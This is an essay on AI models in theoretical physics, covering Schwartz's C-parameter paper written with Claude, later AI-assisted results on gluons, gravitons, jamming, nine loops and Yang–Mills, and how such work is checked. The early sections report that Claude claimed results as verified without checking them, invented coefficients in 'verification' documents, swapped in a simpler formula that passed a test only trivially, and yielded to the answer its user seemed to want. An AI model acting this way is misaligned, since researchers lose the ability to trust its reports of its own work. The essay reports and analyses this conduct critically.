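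Schwartz's most general complaint is that Claude reported things as verified when it had not checked them. The December draft has a clear example. Each piece of the factorization formula has an anomalous dimension, a number describing how it changes with the energy scale, and these numbers must balance. The draft uses this condition to predict the soft function's number from the others, then presents a direct calculation that agrees perfectly. But the prediction relied on the wrong jet functions, so a sound calculation should have disagreed with it. The final paper has a completely different expression.

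Readers can spot smaller examples without knowing much physics. One line of the draft is meant to show that three logarithms cancel. A minus sign on one side of the equals sign becomes a plus sign on the other, and the text then sets the result to zero, although neither side is zero. Elsewhere the arithmetic leads to −1. The text then multiplies by an extra 4, which it attributes partly to the coefficient being calculated, and the next sentence states that the coefficient is confirmed to be 4.

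Claude also invented coefficients. When Schwartz asked it to show that the resummed formula reduced to the ordinary one in the right limit, it kept writing "verification" documents with terms that appeared nowhere in the paper. He found these terms by reading the documents, and Claude admitted inventing them when he objected. He tried two fairly crude remedies. He added a standing instruction that Claude must never skip steps with phrases such as "this becomes", and must either show the calculation or write that it did not know. He also asked it repeatedly to check again until it found nothing new, because it tended to stop after finding one error. He writes that the standing instructions helped a little, but not enough.

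Claude also oversimplified twice. It first asserted, without deriving it, that soft radiation raises C in proportion to its energy. When Schwartz made it start from scratch, it found that the effect also depends on the square of the out-of-plane direction. Later, he gave it instructions for programming the next level of accuracy, but it substituted a simpler formula modelled on other examples. The formula passed the test only because it trivially reduced to the right answer, and the problem took hours to debug. The final paper leaves the higher accuracy to future work.

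### Checking one model with another

Schwartz had Claude write out every calculation in far more detail than the paper needed, then gave the write-ups to GPT and Gemini to check. The models caught each other's errors, and he took agreement among all three as a good sign. GPT also solved the hardest integral, for the soft function, and Claude incorporated the result. The final paper gives Claude slightly too much credit, because its abstract and statement of contributions credit Claude with all the calculations, while its acknowledgments thank GPT-5.2 and Gemini only for "helpful contributions".

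Agreement among the three models was not enough, however. Calculations of this kind produce infinite terms, and a standard convention called MS-bar removes them along with certain constants, including log(4π). None of the three models applied it correctly, so a log(4π) was left in. Schwartz found this error and a few missing terms by going through the calculations himself. He doesn't describe the correction, but the formulas in the final paper don't have the extra log(4π). Models that have learned from much the same textbooks and papers may well make the same mistakes, in which case checking with a third model adds less assurance than it seems to.

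Schwartz also had to tell Claude which tests to run, such as checking whether the answer depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. These tests are routine in his field, and each one exposed bugs. He writes that a student who did not know how to do such a check might need two weeks, whereas Claude understood a brief instruction and finished in about five minutes.

The final paper still contains some errors. Where it combines the different kinds of radiation, the three jets together contribute +4K(ln c)/c and the soft function contributes −4K(ln c)/c. These add up to zero, but the next formula has −8K. A few lines later, the paper drops a factor of two and arrives at K, which is Catani and Webber's coefficient. A soft term of −8K would lead to that result correctly, and would also make the arbitrary scale drop out of the answer. The leading term of the soft function, one of the paper's new ingredients,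 is therefore probably too small by a factor of two. The main text also gives the product of two jet directions as 3, where the appendix has 3/2.

None of this necessarily affects the final plot, which at this accuracy depends mainly on standard evolution equations. The paper also shows that the resummed curve tracks the known logarithms when the resummation is switched off. But the fault is the one Schwartz describes in the earlier drafts, a correct result whose stated steps do not lead to it.

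### Two weeks of work

The totals at the end of the essay are 270 sessions, 51,248 messages, 110 drafts, about 36 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and some 40 hours of computing for the simulations. Schwartz estimates that he spent 50 to 60 hours supervising. That works out to about 15 messages for each minute of supervision, so most of them must have been automatic traffic between Claude and its tools rather than prompts he typed.

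He estimates that the project would have taken one to two years with a second-year student, or three to five months if he had worked alone without AI. From this he concludes that Claude sped up his own research tenfold. Three to five months is roughly six to eleven times as long as two weeks, so tenfold is towards the top of his range. The "two weeks instead of the usual year" in the essay's summary is a comparison with the student project. Both time estimates are one expert's guesses about work that nobody did. A later section covers how to count such savings.

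How the time was divided is more solid evidence. The first pass took hours and the first draft three days. Getting the results right took about another week, and most of the remaining time went on the wording and figures. Claude very quickly produced a draft that looked like a paper, but Schwartz spent most of the two weeks turning that draft into a real paper.

Schwartz writes that "AI is not doing end-to-end science yet", and he places Claude Opus 4.5 at the level of a second-year graduate student. The comparison is a useful guide to the kind of problem Claude can handle, but it is misleading about the kind of supervision Claude needs. As Schwartz remarks, no student would hand over a complete draft after three days and call it perfect. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) has a more fitting category, the "AI supervised research assistant", which does nontrivial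 work while people provide guidance, feedback and verification. It distinguishes this from an autonomous AI scientist.

Schwartz asked whether any set of prompts could get a model to write a good physics paper. He showed that one could, but he wrote many of his prompts only after finding a particular mistake. Someone who gave the same prompts to a fresh copy of Claude would probably meet different mistakes and would need to recognise them.

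### Physicists' responses

According to Schwartz, the paper caused a stir. Physics groups around the world invited him to explain it, and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton held an emergency meeting about language models soon after he visited in January. In March he spoke at the American Physical Society's summit in Denver, where he predicted that models would surpass human intelligence within five years. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, disagreed strongly. He argued, as Chua (2026) reports in *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*, that models give the consensus answer to hard questions, while physicists do their best work when they depart from it, and that asking good questions was still entirely a human skill. Schwartz partly agrees on that last point, writing in his essay that models lack "taste", a sense of which directions are worth pursuing. Both men thought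 that AI might learn to ask good questions within a decade.

The physicist Douglas Natelson responded to the essay in a blog post, *AI and the practice of theoretical physics* (2026). He wrote that Schwartz was not exactly unbiased, since the essay appears on Anthropic's site and recommends a subscription. He also noted that it doesn't discuss how much money and energy the tools use. He added that a colleague had found them much less effective on poorly explored problems, and that university research exists partly to train people. This last objection seems to me the hardest to answer with the experiment, because a second-year project is also meant to train the student, which the paper does not measure.

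Schwartz delegated to Claude the routine work through which, as he says himself, students mainly learn.

Anonymous readers of the blog were harsher. One objected to the "absurd" number of interactions and asked how many problems Schwartz had tried before he found one that worked. The essay describes only this one, though it says that in his research since then he tries ambitious problems and most of them fail. Another reader suspected that a model could reach a new factorization theorem by interpolating from what it had already seen. The December draft partly supports this, since Claude got the jet functions wrong by interpolating from the 2022 paper.

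A string theorist had ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6 write a paper section by section and found that it would need heavy revision. *AI usage in string theory, a case study* (2026) nevertheless suggests reversing the usual order, so that AI writes the entire paper first and people then do the calculations to check it. Schwartz more or less worked this way, and his account shows the risk, because a polished draft made a wrong formula look right for a while to an expert who had co-written the paper the formula came from.

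### The paper since then, and newer models

In March Schwartz wrote that people were using the result for physics and that a comparison with experimental data was under way. Data are sparse above the shoulder, as the paper acknowledges, so a precise test may have to wait for a future collider. Papers about AI also cite it. *Agentic AI -- Physicist Collaboration in Experimental Particle Physics* (2026) reports a measurement that physicists made with Claude and GPT on old collider data, and *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) is about formal verification. Others include *A Scientific Human-Agent Reproduction Pipeline* (2026) and *When Does Critique Improve AI-Assisted Theoretical Physics?* (2026). These citations fit Schwartz's view that this may be his most important paper because of its method rather than its physics.

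Models have improved a lot since Claude Opus 4.5. In September 2026, von Hippel's *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026) described how a newer Claude met a challenge in particle theory within a month of his setting it. By November, GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90 per cent of a set of unpublished physics problems that each take leading researchers about a day, according to Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026).

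Schwartz has also changed his approach. *Claude-shaped science* (October 2026) describes how he stopped fighting Claude and let it look for problems that suit it. This led to BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations, which Claude connected to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first, the connections were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable, and Schwartz brought in specialists to steer the work towards questions that matter in their fields.

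Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the C-parameter experiment with a newer model. A clean repeat would be hard now because the finished paper, the flawed draft and an essay that names the main error are all online, and a model could have learned from them. A better test would be the D-parameter, a related measure of shape with a shoulder at D = 27/32. The paper describes it as a natural next step whose derivation should be analogous, but Claude went wrong the first time by making the same assumption.

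## New results: gluons, gravitons, cosmic strings and nine loops

Schwartz had picked a calculation he could have done himself. Other physicists have since given models problems that they had failed to solve, or that they expected to remain unsolved for years. The first case to get much attention began after Lupsasca moved to OpenAI and invited Andrew Strominger, his former doctoral adviser, to try a hard problem on the company's models.

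Strominger picked a problem about gluons. According to Harvard University, several physicists had worked on it together without solving it, but they understood it well enough to state it clearly. Neither Strominger nor Lupsasca expected a breakthrough.

### The gluon amplitude that should have been zero

A gluon's spin can point along its direction of travel (positive helicity) or against it (negative helicity). A single-minus amplitude describes an interaction in which exactly one gluon has negative helicity. Theorists usually start at tree level, the first approximation, which leaves out every diagram with a closed loop. The textbook answer for a single-minus amplitude at tree level is zero. When two gluons have negative helicity, the answer is a famous short fraction that Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found in 1986. Krys, in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, recalls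 using both results throughout a doctorate on amplitudes and never having a reason to question the zero.

The textbook argument starts by counting vectors. Every gluon has a polarisation vector, and each term in the amplitude multiplies vectors in pairs to get ordinary numbers. A tree diagram with n gluons supplies at most n − 2 momentum vectors, too few to pair with all n polarisation vectors, so every term includes at least one product of two polarisation vectors. Each polarisation vector also depends on a reference direction, which the theorist can choose freely because it doesn't affect the final answer. If the theorist uses the negative gluon's momentum as the reference for all the positive gluons, every product of two polarisation vectors is zero, and so is every term.

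That choice is not always allowed. The momentum of a massless particle splits into two spinors, λ and λ̃. The bracket ⟨ij⟩ is zero when the λ spinors of particles i and j are parallel, and [ij] is zero when their λ̃ spinors are. If gluon 1 is the negative gluon, the choice above puts ⟨1i⟩ in the denominator of the polarisation vector of each positive gluon i. When all the λ spinors are parallel, these denominators are zero and the argument no longer holds.

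In ordinary spacetime, λ̃ is the complex conjugate of λ (up to a sign), so if one set of spinors is parallel, the other is too, and all the particles travel in the same direction. The two sets are independent only if the momenta are complex or spacetime has two time dimensions. Then the λ spinors can be parallel while the λ̃ spinors are not, which is called the half-collinear regime. Strominger and two colleagues, David Skinner of Cambridge and Alfredo Guevara of the Institute for Advanced Study, realised that the single-minus amplitude need not be zero there. Krys is almost certain that this idea came from people alone. The result doesn't change any prediction for a real collider, but theorists often study unphysical settings like this one to find structure that is hard to see in the physical case.

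Guevara worked out an extremely complicated expression for the amplitude, which the physicists wrote out for three, four, five and six gluons. It grew very quickly with each extra gluon. They suspected that a simple formula existed but couldn't find one. In spring 2025 they tried ChatGPT, which "just fumbled", Strominger told Harvard's reporter.

GPT-5.2 Pro did much better. It helped the physicists identify an even more restricted region, in which the negative gluon decays into the positive ones, and there it simplified all four cases. Write s_ij for the sign of [ij], which is either +1 or −1. For four gluons the amplitude is then, apart from factors that enforce the half-collinear condition,

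¼ (s₁₂ + s₂₃)(s₃₄ + s₄₁).

Each bracket equals 2, 0 or −2, so the whole expression is always 1, 0 or −1. The model then conjectured that for n gluons there are n − 2 factors of this kind. Matt von Hippel, a former amplitudes researcher who blogs as 4gravitons, thinks this guess was fairly easy once the short formulas were side by side. Finding the region and simplifying the formulas were harder.

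OpenAI also gave the problem to an unreleased model, which Strominger nicknamed "Super Chat". In von Hippel's reconstruction, this model started from the physicists' long formulas, with a more specific prompt than GPT-5.2 Pro had received. It ran for about 12 hours without further input, found the same general formula and proved it. The physicists spent another week breaking down the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. They also confirmed that the formula satisfies Weinberg's soft theorem, which describes how an amplitude behaves as one particle's energy goes to zero.

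The headline of OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), gives GPT-5.2 more credit than the summary below it. According to the summary, GPT-5.2 proposed the formula, the internal model proved it, and the authors verified it.

### From gluons to gravitons

The physicists then gave GPT-5.2 Pro the finished gluon paper and asked it to construct the corresponding amplitudes for gravitons, the quantum particles of gravity. They published the result on 4 March, 19 days after announcing the gluon formula. Lupsasca describes the work in OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026).

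Gravitons need a different kind of formula from gluons. Theorists can split a gluon amplitude into parts in which the gluons have a fixed order around a ring, and the four-gluon formula above follows that order, from s₁₂ round to s₄₁. Gravitons have no such order, so their formula must treat all the positive ones alike. The model used the directed matrix-tree theorem to construct such a formula.

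In this theorem, a tree is a way of joining points with lines so that exactly one path connects any two of them. Suppose each line between points i and j has a weight w_ij, and the weight of a tree is the product of the weights of its lines. Three points can form three trees, whose weights add up to

w₁₂w₂₃ + w₁₂w₁₃ + w₁₃w₂₃.

The theorem gives the same sum as a determinant, which for three points is

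(w₁₂ + w₁₃)(w₁₂ + w₂₃) − w₁₂².

With ten points there are 100 million trees, but the determinant only involves a nine-by-nine matrix. In the directed version, a line can have a different weight in each direction.

Lupsasca calls the technique "beautiful and surprising", though Bo Feng and Song He had already used a matrix-tree theorem in 2012 to connect determinants and diagrams for other graviton amplitudes. But nothing in Lupsasca's account suggests that anyone told the model to use it, and choosing a suitable tool from related papers is a large part of what an experienced collaborator does.

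GPT-5.2 Pro also wrote a preliminary draft of the paper. After further exchanges with the model, the authors found that the amplitudes fit an infinite set of symmetries that Roger Penrose had studied in classical gravity half a century earlier. They proved the formulas with standard methods and checked them against known physical limits. According to Lupsasca, much of the time between the two papers went into checking and writing rather than generating conjectures.

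OpenAI published the transcript of the first exchange with the model about gravitons, but not the prompts for the gluon work. The graviton paper is therefore better evidence of what the model can do, even though the original idea behind both papers came from people.

### How original was it?

Lupsasca told Harvard's reporter that the gluon formula was the first significant discovery in theoretical physics "done by an AI". Strominger said his group might have found the trick the next day, or might never have found it.

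Von Hippel compares the internal model's 12-hour run to what an unusually bright student might contribute over a project of several months. In such projects, senior researchers notice something odd and work out a few messy cases, and then a student looks for the general formula. Guevara played that role when von Hippel helped mentor him during his master's degree. Von Hippel estimates that a student might need a couple of weeks to simplify the formulas with computer algebra, and that a suitable senior researcher could perhaps do the whole project faster than the model did.

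Krys was much more impressed. He agrees that the simplification is work for a doctoral student, though he says it takes far more than pressing a "simplify" button. But he puts his own chance of finding the proof without strong help below 5 per cent, and thinks it would probably have taken a very experienced team. He found the graviton paper harder still, and guesses that top researchers in the field would have needed weeks or months to produce it.

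The two disagree most about the proof. Von Hippel finds most of it not terribly difficult, but its opening uses an idea from time-ordered perturbation theory, an old way of calculating that none of the authors is known for using regularly. He writes that a student who brought in that idea would have shown real initiative by talking to people outside the group. A language model has been trained on papers from the whole field, so he finds the same step useful but less impressive coming from a model. Krys admires this ability to combine knowledge from many parts of the subject. Both are describing the same strength, which matters more to someone who wants a result than to someone who wants to know whether the model thinks like a physicist.

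Krys tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could find the flaw in the textbook argument. It could, but only after he gave it a hint. The hint was a lot of help, because the physicists' achievement was to suspect a flaw in a result that almost everyone in the field took for granted.

Von Hippel doubts that models lack creativity in principle. In a 4 gravitons blog post that predates his detailed critique, he argues that new ideas are mostly old ones recombined and filtered through experience. He also argues that physicists rarely write down how they arrived at their ideas, so a model trained on papers gets few examples of how people come up with them. If he is right, transcripts like the one from the graviton project could eventually become useful training material. On the Latent Space podcast, Lupsasca named creativity and verification as the two big things missing from the models.

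*LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), from the rival company Anthropic, calls the gluon formula genuinely new and raises the question of how far the method generalises. The graviton paper shows that the method extends to at least one related theory, where the same researchers already suspected a similar result.

### Cosmic strings

Cosmic strings are hypothetical, extremely thin strands of energy that may have formed in the early universe. A closed loop of string would vibrate and give off gravitational waves at a base frequency and its multiples, called harmonics. To predict the signal, physicists need to know how much power goes into each harmonic.

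For one simple family of loops, made of straight segments, the power in harmonic N is proportional to I(N, α)/N², where

I(N, α) = ∫ F(e₁) F(e₂) dΩ and F(t) = [1 − (−1)ᴺ cos(πNt)] / (1 − t²).

The integral covers every direction in which the loop can radiate. For each direction, e₁ and e₂ are the cosines of its angles with two fixed axes, and α is the angle between the axes. A computer can evaluate the integral numerically, but the cosines in the integrand oscillate faster as N grows, and the denominators go to zero along the axes.

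The GPT-5 report by Bubeck and colleagues includes an early attempt at this problem, which produced only approximations. In 2026 Michael Brenner, Vincent Cohen-Addad and David Woodruff obtained exact solutions with Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning model from Google. They put the model inside a tree search, a program that explores many approaches, extends the promising ones and abandons the rest. The program also tested the model's formulas against numerical values of the integral and gave the model the results.

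The system found six methods. The most elegant expands F in Gegenbauer polynomials, whose weight here is 1 − t². Each coefficient comes from integrating the product of F, one of these polynomials and the weight. The weight cancels the denominator of F, leaving an ordinary integral of a polynomial and a cosine. The integral over all directions then becomes a sum.

People chose the problem, wrote the prompts and set the constraints on the search. Within those limits the system could do a lot unsupervised, because a definite integral has a single correct value. A program can compute that value numerically and reject any formula that doesn't match it.

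### A proof about jammed particles

When grains or marbles are packed tightly enough, they lock together and behave like a solid. Physicists call this jamming. Near the jamming point, very small gaps and very weak forces between particles follow power laws, and the exponents appear to be the same for many different materials.

In 2014 five physicists, including Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi, calculated the exponents for an idealised model by solving its equations numerically. They got 0.41269 for the gaps and 0.42311 for the forces. The two values fit a simple relation, 1/(2 + 0.42311) = 0.41269. Agreement to five digits can convince a physicist that such a relation is exact, but it doesn't explain why the relation holds.

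The theory left a mathematical problem that Zamponi and Parisi, who won a Nobel Prize in 2021, could not solve for ten years. They solved it with Claude's help in 2026, according to Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam*. Claude first reproduced the old numerical results and then proposed a proof, which had to be corrected.

Here a reproduction was direct preparation for new work. Once Claude's programs gave the known exponents, the physicists had some assurance that it had set up the equations correctly. Matching those numbers did not show whether each step of a proof was valid, so experts still needed to read the proof.

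### Nine loops

A loop is a closed path in a Feynman diagram, a drawing physicists use to keep track of an interaction. In a tree diagram, which has no loops, the momenta of the incoming and outgoing particles determine the momentum along every line. Each loop adds an unknown momentum, and the theorist has to integrate over all its possible values in four dimensions. A nine-loop diagram therefore requires 36 integrals, and the number of diagrams also grows very rapidly with the number of loops. Each extra loop makes the prediction more precise, but most calculations for real particles stop at two or three.

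Theorists have got much further in planar N=4 super-Yang–Mills theory, an idealised relative of the theory of gluons that has far more symmetry. It is useful for testing methods, though it doesn't describe the real world. The amplitudes for four and five particles are known to every order, so the six-particle amplitude is the first hard one. Lance Dixon, a physicist at SLAC and Stanford, and his collaborators extended the calculation from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023.

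To reach eight loops, they started from a simpler quantity, called a form factor, which they had already computed to eight loops. A surprising correspondence called antipodal duality let them convert it into the amplitude on part of the space of possible momenta, and they then extended the answer to the rest. Reaching nine loops the same way would have required a nine-loop form factor.

In August 2026 von Hippel challenged AI companies to do something meaningful in his old field. One task he proposed in 4 gravitons' *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (2026) was calculating the six-particle amplitude at nine loops. The idea came from a June conference in Dixon's honour, where the physicist Anastasia Volovich had called the calculation a benchmark for any "AI takeover". Von Hippel thought researchers knew how to do it in principle but lacked the computing power. A model limited to an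 academic's budget would therefore need a cleverer method, and he considered this a better test than asking whether its ideas were new.

Two physicists at Anthropic told him at the end of the month that they had done it. They used Claude Fable 5.1, a publicly available model, in Claude Science, the company's system for researchers. *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (张, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, gives the details. The physicists described the problem to Claude in one sentence and then only asked for progress reports every few hours. The run lasted several days.

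Claude used the bootstrap, a method that Dixon and others had developed over many years. A theorist writes the answer as a combination of all the functions it could contain, with unknown coefficients, then uses known properties of the answer to fix them. This avoids evaluating the integrals that diagrams represent. For example, suppose a function has the form a + bx + cx², stays the same when x is replaced by 1 − x, and equals 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = ½. The symmetry requires b = −c, the value at 0 requires a = 0, and the value at ½ then requires b = 4, so the function is 4x − 4x².

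At nine loops the same reasoning involves an enormous system of equations. Claude did the calculation in two independent ways, and all of the more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients agreed. Each method cost about $1,000 to $2,000. 吕 (2026) reports in *从物理难题到哥德巴赫猜想，头部AI公司加速挺进科学研究前沿* that one of them ran on 96 processors for about a week. Von Hippel notes in 4 gravitons' *It Got to My Field* (2026) that at least 90 per cent of the computing cost went to running the model rather than to the calculation itself.

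Dixon verified the result independently, and Anthropic put the files online. He had thought a direct calculation at nine loops was too difficult and was surprised that Claude had managed it. He also said that Claude mainly used tools that people had built, and that the real breakthrough would come when AI proposed new physical principles. Von Hippel says he was surprised that Anthropic's physicists approached Dixon only after solving the problem, because he had expected them to speak to an expert first.

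Von Hippel, whom Anthropic paid to write about the result, had not seen the run's logs but found the account believable. One reason is that anyone can use the same model, so other physicists would soon find out if the company had exaggerated.

The nine-loop amplitude was an easier test of inventiveness than he had intended, because the computing barrier was much lower than he had thought and Claude didn't need a new method to get past it. Another group obtained most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI. The result is better evidence that a model can follow a long and difficult procedure for days without losing track. That is a large improvement on eight months earlier, when Schwartz's Claude needed far closer supervision. Von Hippel doubts that anyone could have done it six months before.

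### The existence of Yang–Mills theory

Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed their type of theory in 1954. Versions of it now describe electromagnetism and both nuclear forces. Physicists make predictions from these theories using thoroughly tested approximations, but mathematicians want an exact definition and a proof that the definition makes sense. A standard approach is to replace spacetime with a grid, define the theory there, and then let the spacing shrink to zero. Nobody had proved that this leads to a consistent interacting theory in four dimensions.

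In late October 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), the announcement included two further claims: a proof that quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and gluons, exists, and the construction of a larger theory that describes the Standard Model at very short distances.

OpenAI initially sent the material to David Gross instead of posting the proof. Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for a discovery about Yang–Mills theories, formed a committee to examine it. The *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara, describes the committee's job as interpreting the result. The committee also includes Arthur Jaffe, who helped write the official description of the Yang–Mills problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute's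 million-dollar Millennium Prizes.

The model's proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step, so the committee concentrated on the definitions. In their statement of 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain that they were checking whether the terms in the Lean proof meant what physicists and mathematicians normally mean by them. A theory of particles that never interact can also satisfy the usual axioms, so even a flawless proof that some theory satisfies them would establish nothing about Yang–Mills.

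The committee did find a problem of this general kind. By 25 November, Douglas and colleagues had concluded that OpenAI's original theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. They formulated stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on.

This settles the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, the version without quarks or other matter. It does not settle the whole Millennium problem, which also asks for a proof of the mass gap. A mass gap means that every particle the theory predicts has at least some minimum mass above zero, even though the gluons in the equations have no mass. Computer simulations strongly support this, and it fits the short range of the strong nuclear force.

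The claims about quarks and the Standard Model were also still open in late November. The committee had been criticized for withholding material, so it released everything else it had received and marked each item unassessed.

The proof gives physicists firmer foundations rather than new predictions, because their approximations already work well. It is new in a different way from the nine-loop result. In 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), von Hippel recalls that he expected this problem to take longer to solve than others. He already knew that AI could solve hard problems, but he thought experts would also have to agree on what counted as a solution to this one. Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge were working on the same problem with language models and posted unfinished work, though OpenAI's timeline puts its own result earlier. Von Hippel suggests that two groups tried partly because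 of the models, since few people would previously have staked a career on a problem like this.

### Human input in the six cases

The table starts with the cases where people contributed most to the solution. Yang–Mills comes last only because OpenAI has said little about how its model reached the proof.

| Case | Source of the problem | What people contributed | What the model contributed | Confirmation |
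|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gluons | Strominger, Skinner and Guevara | The flaw in the textbook argument and the formulas for three to six gluons | A simpler region, the general formula and its proof | The authors checked it by hand for a week |
| Jamming | Parisi and Zamponi's earlier research | The theory, the original numerical results and work on the final proof | A reproduction of the numerical results and a first proof | The physicists worked through the proof after its correction |
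| Gravitons | The gluon team | The gluon paper as a model, follow-up questions and checks | The method, the formulas and a first draft | The authors proved the formulas and tested known limits |
| Cosmic strings | An integral from the GPT-5 report | Prompts, the search program and its constraints | Six ways of solving the integral | Comparison with numerical values |
| Nine loops | Volovich and von Hippel | One sentence, requests for progress reports and the published method | The whole calculation, in two ways | The two ways agreed, and Dixon verified the result |
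| Yang–Mills | A long-standing problem in mathematical physics | Earlier mathematical work; guidance during the run undisclosed | A proof in Lean | Lean checked the logic, and Gross's committee tested the theorem's meaning |

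## How the results are checked and how the time saved is counted

Physicists confirmed these six results in different ways, from a week of algebra by hand to a proof in Lean. Each kind of check can miss different errors. Checking often takes longer than prompting, so the time a model saves depends largely on how long the checking takes.

### Five kinds of check, from weakest to strongest

Agreement between models is a weak check because they can share the same mistake. Suppose three models each get a certain step wrong one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong together only once in a thousand times. But if the mistake comes from something that most textbooks explain badly, they could all be wrong almost one time in ten. Schwartz saw a shared mistake when Claude, GPT and Gemini all mishandled the same subtraction convention. Asking one model to look again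 can be even less reliable. Schwartz found that if he pressed Claude for long enough, it gave him the answer he seemed to want, whether or not it could justify that answer.

A physicist can also test a formula in a special case where the answer is already known. For example, the black hole generators must turn into the flat ones when the mass and spin are zero. Suppose a model had written M² + a² in the denominator of H₊ instead of the correct M² − a². The flat limit would still come out right, because both expressions are then zero. The faulty formula would also be right for every black hole that doesn't rotate, and would fail only for the rotating ones that Lupsasca was interested in. Symmetry tests have a similar weakness. A graviton formula must stay the same when two positive gravitons swap places, but many wrong formulas also pass that test.

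Putting in numbers would expose the faulty sign immediately. The correct H₊ turns the solution (r − M)x into exactly 1. With M = 1, a = ½, r = 3 and x = ½, the faulty version gives about 1.034.

However, numerical checks cover only the cases that someone tries, and a pattern that fits those cases can fail at the next one. For example, joining every pair of points on a circle with straight lines divides it into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points, but 31, not 32, for six. GPT-5.2 Pro guessed the gluon formula from the amplitudes for three to six gluons, so agreement with those four cases could not show that it holds for more. According to OpenAI, the physicists therefore also showed that the formula satisfies the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method for building each amplitude out of smaller ones, which covers any number of gluons.

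Some errors in Schwartz's December draft cancelled in the final answer, and a person who derives a result line by line can find such errors. But experts can accept a wrong step because it looks reasonable. In the report by Bubeck and colleagues, the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes asking GPT-5 whether a certain set of functions was compact, which roughly means that any infinite sequence from the set has a part that settles to a limit. The model's answer was no, with the Hermite functions as a counterexample. Far enough from the centre, each of these functions is smaller than a certain bell curve, and Gowers was convinced.

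He noticed only while writing up the episode that one bell curve had to cover all the Hermite functions everywhere, not just each of them far from the centre. He asked GPT-5 Pro, which gave a short proof that this is impossible. The average of x² for the nth Hermite function is n + ½, so the functions spread out without limit as n grows.

A formal proof leaves no gaps in the argument, but people still have to check that the theorem means what they think it means, as Gross's committee did for Yang–Mills theory. Formal proofs used to take so long to write that few people attempted them for long arguments. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had produced one for Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles's original proof runs to 129 pages and took months to verify, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026). In August, Anthropic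 used both of the stronger checks on a new theorem about the Riemann zeta function. Two of its mathematicians validated Claude's paper, and Claude also produced a formally verifiable proof.

This ranking is only a rough guide. For a definite integral, a precise numerical value may be more convincing than an expert's reading of the derivation. Lean helps less with a calculation like Schwartz's, which depends on approximations that nobody has turned into theorems.

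### Why a formula is quicker to check than a paper

Finding the black hole symmetries took Lupsasca days, but anyone can check them by substitution. The flat version shows how. Write Lψ for the left-hand side of the flat equation, so that ψ is a solution when Lψ = 0. The stretching symmetry H₀ satisfies

L(H₀ψ) = H₀(Lψ) + 2Lψ.

If ψ is a solution, both terms on the right are zero, so H₀ψ is also a solution. This proof takes a few lines of calculus and covers every solution. The black hole generators satisfy similar identities, with a function of r and x in place of the 2. A computer algebra program can confirm these identities in seconds.

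Substitution only works when the model proposes a symmetry. GPT-5 Pro first replied that the equation had no interesting symmetries, so there was nothing to substitute. To check that reply, a physicist would have to do the whole search or find a symmetry the model had missed. Substitution also doesn't show that a list of symmetries is complete.

A long paper can rarely be checked by verifying one identity. If it has 200 steps, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is only 13 per cent. A wrong formula near the beginning can also affect everything after it. There is no simple equation for checking Schwartz's final curve for the C-parameter, and the simulations and older results he compared it with tested only parts of it. That is why it took him hours to confirm an error that he could then describe to Claude in two sentences.

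### The speed-up formula

The time saved can be written as a ratio:

S = T_alone / (T_prompting + T_checking)

T_alone is the time people would need to reach the same checked result without the model. T_prompting is the time they spend setting up the problem and guiding the model, and T_checking is the time they spend on its output. The model's own running time doesn't count if people can do something else while it works.

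Latent Space reports that generating the graviton paper's results took less than three days and verifying them took three weeks. The verification had probably begun by the first announcement, in which OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 had already helped extend the result to gravitons. That would explain why it took longer than the 19 days between the two announcements.

Nobody measured T_alone, though Krys guessed that top researchers would have needed weeks or months. If it was three months, or about 90 days, then:

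- Counting only the three days of generation, S = 90/3 = 30.
- Counting the checking as well, S = 90/24, or just under 4.
- If the work would have taken people six weeks, S = 42/24, or less than 2.

A faster model would hardly change this. Even if it had produced the results instantly from a single prompt, three weeks of checking would still have limited S to 90/21, or about 4.3. However fast the model is, S cannot exceed T_alone/T_checking. OpenAI says the authors also spent those three weeks writing, but a finished paper requires both tasks, and T_alone includes both.

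The table makes several comparisons using Schwartz's figures, based on a 40-hour week when he is working alone and one hour a week when he is meeting with a student.

| What is compared | Without AI | With Claude | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz alone, by the calendar | 3–5 months | 2 weeks | 6.5–11 |
| Schwartz alone, in working hours | 520–870 hours | 50–60 hours | 9–17 |
| Schwartz and a second-year student, by the calendar | 1–2 years | 2 weeks | 26–52 |
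| Schwartz's own hours when supervising a student | 50–100 hours | 50–60 hours | 0.8–2 |

The last two rows describe the same student project. Claude finished it much sooner than a student would have, but may not have saved Schwartz much time as a supervisor. His estimates for working alone also overstate the time Claude saved if he would have been teaching and running other projects during those months. If he had worked half-time, the range in the second row would fall to roughly 4 to 9.

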